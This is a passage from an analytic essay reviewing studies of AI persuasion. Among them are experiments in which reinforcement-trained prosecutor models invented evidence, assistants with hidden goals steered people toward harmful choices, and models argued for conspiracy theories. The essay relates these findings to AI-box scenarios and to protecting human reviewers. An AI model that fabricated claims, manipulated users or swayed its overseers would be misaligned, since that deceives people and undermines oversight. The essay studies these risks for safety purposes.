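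A fixed list also allows self-fulfilling answers. If investors follow a system that names next week's best stock, their purchases may make the prediction come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the "counterfactual" oracle, removes the incentive to influence readers in this way. The system earns a reward only on rare occasions when nobody sees its answer and an automatic process later compares the answer with what happened.

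They trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecasts but stayed above zero when people did, because publishing a forecast changed the profits. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6 was published. The design also works only for questions whose answers the automatic process can check.

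### Language models as advisers

In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models play both the persuader and the decision-maker in courtroom, recommendation-letter and law-enforcement scenarios. They report that their method reproduced the classic theoretical results in ordinary language.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, measured how far a model could move another model's stance on a disputed claim, on a scale from 1 to 7. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest persuader they tested, gained 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. Gains were generally larger when the listener already gave the claim a medium or high probability, which roughly fits the theory, since a listener just below her threshold needs the least evidence. The result also depended heavily on the listener. A single message from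 DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B, a small model, by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama-3.1-8B. Perfectly rational listeners with the same prior and evidence would not differ like this.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of the truthful-adviser assumption. The researchers used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One language model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and another played a juror who stated a probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The researchers then trained the prosecutor by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. The reward was the change in the juror's belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

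After training, one small prosecutor model shifted a juror who began at 10% by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 49. Training also increased the amount of evidence the model invented, from about one piece per trial to more than six. Some honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication.

The juror did not behave like the theory's rational judge. A judge who starts at a well-founded 10% and knows how the prosecutor selects his evidence must average 10% at the end, whatever the prosecutor says, but this juror averaged about 96%. Either 10% was far too low for these trials or the juror believed claims it should have discounted. The jurors were language models, so the figures can't be applied to people, although human readers also often miss inaccurate claims.

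Not all of the inventions were deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutor models whether their fabricated claims were true, the models accepted some of them as fact, more often when asked in the middle of the trial. Training a model to recognise fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. Combining instructions on acceptable methods, a few honest examples and a penalty for misconduct worked best. Someone must detect misconduct to penalise it, which was feasible here because every trial came with a complete list of the genuine evidence.

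## AI against expert human persuaders

The juror in the simulated Old Bailey trials was a language model, so its change of mind is weak evidence about how people respond. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested human listeners and compared AI systems with some of the most skilled human persuaders they could recruit. Their four experiments comprised 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the researchers worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They preregistered every experiment, filing their plans before collecting data so that they could not switch to a more flattering analysis unnoticed. A revised version of the paper, from November 2026, adds a follow-up survey and changes the donation figure given in June.

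### The contests

In the first three experiments, each listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. The proposals included raising the state pension age and returning historic objects such as the Parthenon Marbles. Software then randomly matched the listener with a person or an AI system, without revealing which, for a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The listener could leave after the second turn, and rated the proposal again at the end. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral subject.

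The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to argue by supplying information. Clark's newsletter, *Import AI 462*, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 as the strongest. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but Hackenburg and colleagues also describe Opus 4.6 as the most consistent performer.

The human persuaders were random laypeople, talented amateurs, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The random laypeople came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and the best tenth earned a £10 bonus. To find the talented amateurs, the researchers held a four-round tournament of 9,475 conversations among 1,154 Prolific workers and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy proposals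 themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers, and earned £140 an hour. In every group except the random laypeople, the four best performers won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

The table gives each group's persuasive effect and the AI's lead over it, in percentage points (pp).

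| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

The best-prepared people were about twice as persuasive as random laypeople, but the AI still beat them. Its lead over the uncoached debaters was 4.6 points in one analysis and 6.0 in a second, which pools the first two experiments but compares the debaters only with AI conversations from their own experiment. The 6.0-point lead is the fairer one to compare with the 4.1-point lead that remained after coaching.

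Group averages could hide a few people who were as good as the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, giving 318 estimates with the coached debaters counted twice. The highest was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9. The researchers had adjusted each estimate towards the group average, a standard correction for small samples that also makes exceptional people look more ordinary. Without the correction, three estimates were significantly above the AI's average. The researchers point out that chance alone would produce about 16 such results, but that number assumes every persuader was really as good as the AI. Most were worse, so chance would produce fewer, and a few people may be able to match the AI.

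The AI led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among listeners who initially disagreed with the proposal, who also had more room to move toward it. The lead was somewhat smaller among listeners who knew more about the issue, falling from 7.0 points at the 25th percentile of prior knowledge to 5.4 points at the 75th.

In the first two experiments, listeners were less likely to drop out when talking with an AI than with a person. This could have distorted the comparison, so the researchers recalculated the results under worst-case assumptions about who had left, and the AI still led. The data are public, so outsiders can check the statistics, but they can read only 24 of the conversations. The AI Security Institute withholds the rest, partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect could help someone train a persuasive model. The institute has a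 better reason for secrecy than the AI-box players had, and it withholds much less.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

People can sometimes catch up with a superior opponent by studying it, as happened in board games after AI overtook the best human players. To test whether the same was true of persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

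The debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the improvement may be due to chance.

The debaters could not match the AI's speed. In the first experiment, they took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words on average, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. So the researchers ran a version of the AI that produced text at roughly the debaters' rate.

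Slowing the replies was simple, because software could hold each one back for about 92 seconds. Controlling their length was harder, since the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers corrected for this by giving each model a new target every day:

next target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. Suppose E is 51 words and M is 60 words halfway through the sample. The model's target for the second half is then (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words, which would bring its overall average to 51.

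At this length and pace, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI was apparently no more persuasive per word than a well-prepared expert, and it won the other contests because it could say far more in the same conversation.

The test does not show whether length or speed mattered more, because the researchers limited both at once. A listener who waits a minute and a half for every reply may also lose interest, whatever the reply says. Some rules slowed the human persuaders down. They could not type while waiting for an answer, and they could not copy and paste, which kept AI-written text out of their replies. Someone who can paste in prepared replies, as a campaigner sending text messages usually can, might lose to the AI by a smaller margin.

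The result suggests limiting how much a system may write to the person who approves its proposals, as a simple precaution. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle is an extreme version of this. But the milder limits in this experiment reduced the AI's effect by only 4.2 points, or about 30%, so a reviewer protected this way would still face a system as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

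### Do facts do the persuading?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's extra words worked because they contained more factual claims. They used an automated system to count the checkable claims in each conversation, whether true or false. The AI made about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The relationship was logarithmic, so an increase from 5 claims to 10 was associated with about the same gain in persuasion as an increase from 20 to 40.

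The listeners' ratings also support this. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each on a 100-point scale. It lowered their enjoyment and their sense of being understood by only about half as much, and it made the AI seem more human. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

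This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. An R² calculated from a few group averages is weak evidence about individual conversations, which vary much more. The researchers also never varied the number of claims alone. Slowing the AI changed the number of claims, the total words and the waiting time together, so any of these might have caused the drop.

The number of claims also does not easily explain the slowed AI's tie with the coached debaters. The paper reports that coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that the debaters went from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12, more than twice as many, but persuaded no better. If the number of claims were all that mattered, the AI should have kept part of its lead. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or done something else well that the count does not measure.

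*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also casts doubt on this point. It found that telling models to persuade with information had no overall advantage over simply telling them to persuade, though it did help one model, Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may supply plenty of information anyway, in which case the instruction would add little, but the result shows that asking for facts does not reliably increase persuasion. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) analyzed the persuaders' wording and tentatively suggested instead that AI is more persuasive because it expresses more conviction than people do.

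Accuracy seems to have mattered little, since inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a new claim arrives about every 23 seconds, which leaves no time to check it. A reader who reasons carefully about each claim can still be misled, because he has to take most of them on trust.

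This makes the conversations hard to classify. Giving someone many true and relevant facts is rational persuasion. If a system supplies more claims than anyone could evaluate, and some are false, it begins to bypass the reader's judgement, even though the text looks like ordinary argument. A developer who rewards a model only for changing minds does nothing to discourage false claims, as the invented evidence in the Old Bailey trials also showed.

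### Persuading people to give money

People can give an opinion about the state pension age without committing to anything, so Hackenburg and colleagues measured a decision in the fourth experiment. Each listener received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, whose canvassing team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve.

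In the revised paper, the AI's advantage is 14.7 percentage points of the bonus, or about 15p per person, up from 10.8 points in the June version. In the June analysis, the AI increased both the share of people who donated and the average amount that donors gave.

Listeners also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive methods the researchers asked about, although its instructions mentioned only one. For example, they were more likely to say the AI had helped them plan how to act. The AI may have used all seven methods well, but people who enjoy a conversation often rate everything about it highly, so the ratings cannot show which method produced the donations.

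Canvassers normally persuade people in person, using their voice and manner, and they lost much of that when they had to type. The result therefore doesn't show that an AI could outdo them in person. But the 2002 claim is about a text-only terminal, and the AI beat the human experts by a clear margin in text.

The experiment supports the claim about decisions but not the claim about resolve. The listeners had just received the pound, the charity was familiar, and none had resolved beforehand to keep the money. Experiments in which people lose out by being persuaded are a harder test.

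Opinion ratings apparently cannot stand in for decisions, although they are cheaper to collect. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people for opinions, signatures on real petitions and donations. Conversations with AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no correlation between the effects on attitudes and the effects on behaviour. Information-dense conversations, which work well for changing opinions, were less effective at producing political action. An AI system might therefore improve a reviewer's opinion of a proposal without getting her to approve it, or get her approval while barely changing her opinion.

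### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues invited everyone from the four experiments to answer the questions again. In the first two experiments, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 after a median of four and a half months, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and the people who responded may differ from those who did not.

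In an earlier study by an overlapping team, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% every month, almost none of it would be left after ten months (0.4^10 ≈ 0.0001). The two studies used different models and participants, but together they suggest that most of the effect disappears within weeks and a small remainder lasts much longer.

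This decay protects people only if it happens before their decision takes effect. A campaign that wants votes in ten months gains little from one conversation. But the charity kept the pounds that people had already given, and a reviewer who approves an irreversible action cannot undo it by changing their mind months later. SoundLogic, the AI-box gatekeeper, also rejected his decision to release the AI only after making it, though he did so sooner.

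A system that talks with someone every day might also renew the effect before it fades. The follow-up did not test this, because nobody in these experiments kept discussing the same proposal with the AI for months. In Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz contests, the AI's persuasiveness declined over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders' did not. That is mildly reassuring, but a quiz is so unlike a working relationship that the result may not carry over.

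### Do more capable models persuade more?

The 2002 claim is about a mind far more capable than any that exists, so the trend in AI persuasiveness matters as much as today's results. The best evidence on that trend comes from the 2025 study, in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The models ranged from small ones that run on a laptop to the largest available in May 2025, and they differed enormously in how much computation their initial training used.

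Across all the models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that ten times as much computation was associated with a 1.59-point increase in persuasive effect (interval 1.07 to 2.13). The best models at the time had an effect of about 10.6 points, so the fitted line predicts about 12.2 for a model trained with ten times as much computation and 13.8 for one with a hundred times as much. Doubling the effect to 21.2 points would take about 6.7 tenfold increases (10.6 / 1.59), or nearly five million times as much computation. This prediction is too far outside the data to take literally, but it shows how slowly size alone would increase persuasion.

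Even that slow trend was clear only among models that the researchers had given the same further training. Among models that companies had prepared for release, each in its own way, the estimated gain per tenfold increase in computation was 0.32 points, and the true gain could easily be zero. How a company trains a model after the initial stage apparently matters more than the amount of computation. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size, released in August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation.

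Training aimed directly at persuasion also made models more persuasive, at least the weaker ones. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change a listener's mind. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of freely available models by 2.3 points on average. According to the study's preprint, one small model improved from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

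Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points, a much smaller effect than many people fear. The models received the listener's opinions and reasons, and in some versions details such as age and political party. Because this was only a short profile of a stranger, the result does not show what a system could do with years of someone's private messages, which is what worried Datawitch after her AI-box game.

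The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would produce an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. Conversations under this combination contained about 22 checkable claims each, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions. When the researchers explicitly told one model to invent information, it did not become significantly more persuasive. This suggests that the inaccuracy is a side effect of producing more claims, but the test was weak because the instruction increased the share of false claims by only 2.5 points.

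Model size mattered even less in an earlier experiment with single written messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested 24 models on 25,982 people and found sharply diminishing returns to size. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on the subject, so a model that already does both every time cannot improve much further.

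That forecast may have underestimated how persuasive later models would be. The 2026 benchmark found that models released in late 2025 were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, whereas earlier work had found no clear difference between older models and the advertisements. Newer generations of models have therefore become more persuasive, even if size is not the main reason.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven earlier studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders. This seems at first to contradict the claim that AI is more persuasive than people. The estimated effect was a Hedges' g of 0.02, which means the AI's advantage was 2% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The confidence interval ran from about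 −0.05 to 0.09, so the results rule out a large average difference in either direction.

The review and the 2026 contests are compatible because they compared different things. The review covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, all older than most of those in the later contests. Seven of its 12 comparisons also used a single written message. A person writing one message can take as long as he likes, and the reader sees about the same amount of text from both sides, so the AI gains nothing from its speed. If AI won the later contests because it can produce more text in the same time, we would expect rough parity in single-message comparisons. The studies' results also varied more than chance would explain, so their average is a poor guide to any particular situation. When the reviewers accounted for several features at once, AI did better against people in conversations than in single messages,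 but they warn that 12 comparisons are too few for such a detailed analysis.

These results suggest that over the next few generations, models will probably become somewhat more persuasive in short conversations, and will improve faster if developers train them to persuade than if they only make them larger. Nothing in the data suggests a sudden jump to near-total control. But the data cannot rule one out for a system that understands people much better than any model tested, because extrapolating from current models assumes that more capable ones will persuade in the same way. There may also be a limit to how far anyone can persuade a listener in 14 minutes. The 2025 study mentions theories that people have such a limit, and if these theories are right, it would also apply to a far more intelligent persuader.

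### From shifted opinions to controlled decisions

A sceptic could accept these figures and still say that the experiments are a long way from a machine taking over a mind. An average shift of 13 points leaves many people on the side where they started. The participants were also paid volunteers, who had nothing to lose by changing their opinion on the monarchy and no reason to resist. In the 2002 dialogue, by contrast, the programmer knows that the machine is trying to get out, believes that releasing it could be disastrous, and has already decided to refuse.

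Most of this objection is right. The experiments establish the opinion claim beyond reasonable doubt and give good support to a small version of the decision claim. They did not test the resolve claim, and an average effect cannot establish the reliability claim. They also measured what the models could do when researchers told them to persuade, not whether a system would try to influence its overseer without being told.

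Some differences suggest that reviewers would be harder to persuade than these listeners. A reviewer often decides a question of fact that a test can settle, such as whether an update contains a fault, rather than a question of opinion, such as whether Britain should keep its monarchy. She probably knows more about the subject than the listeners did, and greater knowledge slightly reduced the AI's lead in the experiments. She can also ask a colleague. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that their human persuaders were strangers to the listeners, and that the AI's advantage may not hold against someone the listener already knows and trusts.

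Other differences make the reviewer's position worse. The researchers doubt that many people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes reading an AI's arguments, but a reviewer's job may require it. The study's participants also discussed subjects that newspapers cover constantly, whereas a reviewer may have no source of information about a proposal except the system that wrote it. This makes the finding that false claims persuade about as well as true ones more worrying for reviewers.

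The comparison with experts is useful even though the effects are modest. Courts and companies already assume that a skilled advocate can mislead an honest and intelligent decision-maker, so they let the other side answer, require a second signature or ask for independent evidence. They do this without believing that advocates can control minds. In these text-based experiments, current AI systems were at least as persuasive as the best human advocates tested. An organisation that takes such precautions against human advocates therefore has no good reason to drop them for an AI.

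## People persuaded against their own interest

The donors in the charity experiment gave up pennies for a cause most people approve of. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They think trained people are already close to the limit of what anyone can achieve. They also object that in many tests of AI persuasion, the listener gives up nothing, or only a small bonus that goes to charity, which people often give willingly.

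To contradict the prediction, a study would need to include trained human persuaders, measure what listeners do rather than what they think, and ask them to act against their own interest. The charity experiment met the first two conditions, but Narayanan and Kapoor discount costs like a donation to Save the Children.

Even a study that met all three conditions might not test the resolve claim. Experimenters have mostly studied people who are wrong about the facts, rather than people who give in after resolving to refuse, because factual errors are easier to create and to correct afterwards.

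### Quiz takers with money to lose

The quiz contests in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* gave quiz takers a financial reason to resist being misled. The researchers recruited 1,242 people online, 888 as quiz takers and 354 as persuaders. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions on subjects such as trivia and the coming days' weather. According to Clark, in *Import AI 414*, participants were paid for their time and earned a bonus if they were the most accurate quiz takers in their group or the most effective persuaders.

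Some quiz takers worked alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either a paid human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The table shows how often quiz takers answered correctly.

| Quiz taker's partner | Partner argued for the right answer | Partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
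| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

When Claude argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it about 46% of the time. People working alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, so Claude's arguments added about 15 wrong answers in every 100, compared with about 8 for paid human persuaders.

A wrong answer reduced the quiz taker's chance of a bonus, so these people did act against their own interest. However, each quiz mixed good and bad advice in roughly equal amounts, and their effects nearly cancelled out. Averaged across the two columns, overall accuracy was about 69% with Claude and 70% with a human, compared with 70% alone. A quiz taker who looked only at her total score would have had little reason to suspect that her adviser had misled her on about half the questions.

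Quiz takers became more suspicious as the quiz went on. Claude began about 13 points more persuasive than the humans, and this lead shrank by about one point with each further question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The decline came mainly from the questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human made no detectable difference to how often they followed that person's advice later.

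In a follow-up, the researchers used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, instead of Claude and replaced some of the questions with ones about finance and conspiracy theories. Bad advice from DeepSeek lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%. On the question types that both experiments shared, DeepSeek was better than the paid humans at misleading people, but not clearly better at guiding them to the right answer.

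The quiz contests weaken the sceptical prediction without refuting it. The humans had a motive to persuade, but they were ordinary online workers with no training in persuasion, and they wrote about 14 words per conversation, compared with Claude's 70. Hölbling and colleagues found rough parity in older studies, which fits the prediction better, but an average over such varied studies cannot settle a question about self-interest.

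### Assistants with a hidden aim

Quiz takers knew that their partner might be trying to mislead them, but people who ask an assistant for shopping advice usually assume that it is on their side. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when that assumption is wrong. They gave 233 participants imaginary problems, either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as a quarrel with a close friend.

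Each problem came with one good option and three harmful ones. The bad fitness trackers, for example, were a suspiciously cheap one available only by pre-order, one over budget, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription. In the emotional problems, the good option was to address the situation actively, and the bad ones were to avoid it, vent, or blame oneself. Participants rated all four options, exchanged at least ten turns with an assistant based on GPT-4o, and then rated the options again.

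One version of the assistant had instructions to help the user. A second had a hidden target among the harmful options, with 100 points for steering the user to it and 50 for steering the user to a different harmful option. A third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, such as guilt and false urgency. All three could see the results of the user's personality test.

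With the manipulative assistants, participants switched to a harmful option in about 60% of the financial cases and 42% of the emotional ones. With the neutral assistant, they did so in 12.8% of the emotional cases and either 35.8% (in the paper's abstract) or 28.3% (in its results) of the financial ones. The difference is large either way, but each combination of assistant and problem type had fewer than 40 participants on average, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

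Giving the assistant the list of tactics made no detectable difference to how many people switched to a harmful option, but it may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial cases, 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the assistant had the list, compared with 13.2% when it did not. Most people in both groups still called the assistant helpful.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective alone is enough to influence people. Their experiment does not quite establish this, because even the assistant without a list of manipulation strategies was told to consider the user's vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy, so it was already trying to manipulate people.

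The choices were also hypothetical. Participants picked a product for an imaginary buyer, based on a request the researchers had written. People spending their own money might have checked the reviews. The study cannot show whether AI is more persuasive than a trained salesperson, because no human persuader took part.

### Gemini 3 Pro on policy, money and health

Akbulut and colleagues used a much larger sample and added real bonus payments. In nine experiments, they tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two health supplements.

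About a third of the participants read one-sided information cards. Another third talked with a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, but was told not to deceive anyone or invent information. The rest talked with a model that was explicitly told to pursue its goal with manipulative cues. The researchers defined eight of these cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency, and "othering and maligning", which means blaming or disparaging another group.

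Afterwards, participants could take a free action, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and could also commit money. In the policy experiments, they could donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group, and in the health experiments, they could give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. In the finance experiments, they received an extra dollar or pound, which they could keep or stake on the mix of funds they had chosen.

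The table gives odds ratios comparing each model with the cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and an asterisk marks ratios whose 95% interval excludes 1. A belief counted as strengthened only if the participant moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

| Outcome and model's instructions | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief flipped, told to manipulate | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
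| Belief flipped, hidden goal only | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
| Belief strengthened, told to manipulate | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| Belief strengthened, hidden goal only | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Cost-free action, told to manipulate | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Cost-free action, hidden goal only | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Money committed, told to manipulate | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |
| Money committed, hidden goal only | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |

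These ratios are easier to judge as probabilities. In the finance experiments, 531 of the 1,020 people who read the cards staked their extra money, which is 52%, or odds of 1.09 (531/489). Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.52 gives odds of about 1.65 for the model instructed to manipulate. Dividing 1.65 by 1 + 1.65 gives a probability of 62%, so the conversation persuaded about 10 more people in every 100 to stake their money. The ratio of 3.44 for flipped beliefs means that 65% changed sides instead of 35%.

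The money results come closest to testing self-interest, but the finance result is weaker evidence than it appears. Staking a pound could return £2, £1 or 50p. If each was equally likely, the average return would be £1.17, so staking the money was a reasonable bet. Participants also staked it on whichever mix of funds they had chosen, even if it was a cautious one. The model may simply have made them more confident about investing.

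The model changed people's minds much more easily than it got them to give up money, whether by donating to a campaign group or paying for a supplement trial, where the effects were small. About 15% of people donated after talking with the model instructed to manipulate, compared with 12% after reading the cards. For the supplements, the figures were 11% and 10%. The intervals for both donation ratios only just include 1, so a small real effect is plausible.

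The health results are also odd because the model with only a hidden goal strengthened beliefs less than the cards did. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from other users. Participants also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on this subject. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health may have made its conversation less engaging. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country doesn't reliably predict results in another.

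### Why more manipulation did not bring more success

In the policy experiments, the researchers also used another language model to identify manipulative cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the persuading model was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when that model had only a hidden goal. But the share of people who changed sides was only slightly higher with the instructions (about 49%) than with the hidden goal alone (46%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

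One reason may be that some cues backfire. People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs or take the action the model was steering them toward, and these appeals were among the most common cues. Conversations that disparaged other groups, or cast doubt on sources such as the news media, were associated with larger changes in belief. If a model uses more cues of every kind, some may make it more persuasive and others less.

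The causation behind these correlations could also run in the opposite direction. A model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign individual cues at random.

The count of cues is also uncertain. The judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples of the cues but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones, and such errors tend to hide a real connection between cues and success. Most of the persuasion probably came from ordinary arguments, which both versions of the model could use freely.

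The health experiments are a partial exception. In them, 55% of people changed their preference after talking with the model instructed to manipulate, compared with 41% for the model with only a hidden goal. The researchers didn't count cues in these conversations, so it isn't clear whether cues made the difference.

A supervisor who filtered an AI system's replies for appeals to guilt and false urgency would miss much of the danger. The model instructed not to deceive was nearly as effective on policy and finance, and most of its replies contained nothing the judge would have flagged.

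### Persuading people of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) varied whether the model's conclusion was true, which Sabour and Akbulut and their colleagues did not do. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government controls people with aircraft trails, and a model then argued for or against it. A separate fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

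The figures below are average changes in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | After arguing for the theory | After arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

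The model was not consistently more persuasive when it argued against conspiracy theories than when it argued for them, except when it had to keep to accurate arguments. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards rarely stopped the standard GPT-4o from arguing for a conspiracy theory, which it did in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them.

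Large changes in belief more often favoured the truth, which the averages don't show. In that experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a theory tended to convince many people that there might be some truth in it, while arguments against it led a smaller number to abandon it almost completely.

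People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against a theory cut the proportion who would post in its favour by about 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that proportion by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, an increase that may have been due to chance, and by even less with Gemini. Costello and colleagues point out that sharing falsehoods can damage a person's reputation. If that explains the result, it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are harder to persuade when they have something to lose.

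#### Correcting the damage

After the experiment, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted one by one in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level.

The correction worked under very favourable conditions. It came immediately, someone knew exactly which claims were false, and nobody had yet acted on them. An organisation that approves a system's proposal and discovers the system's false claims a month later has none of these advantages.

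#### Telling the model to be accurate

A few lines of text instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting conspiracy theories by about 60% and left the effect of debunking them almost unchanged. In about 15% of conversations, the model no longer argued for the theory and often ended up arguing against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85%, it still argued for the theory, but belief rose by only about 7.6 points, 64% of the usual effect. Together, these results give an average increase of 0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4, or about 4.3 points, close to the measured 4.6.

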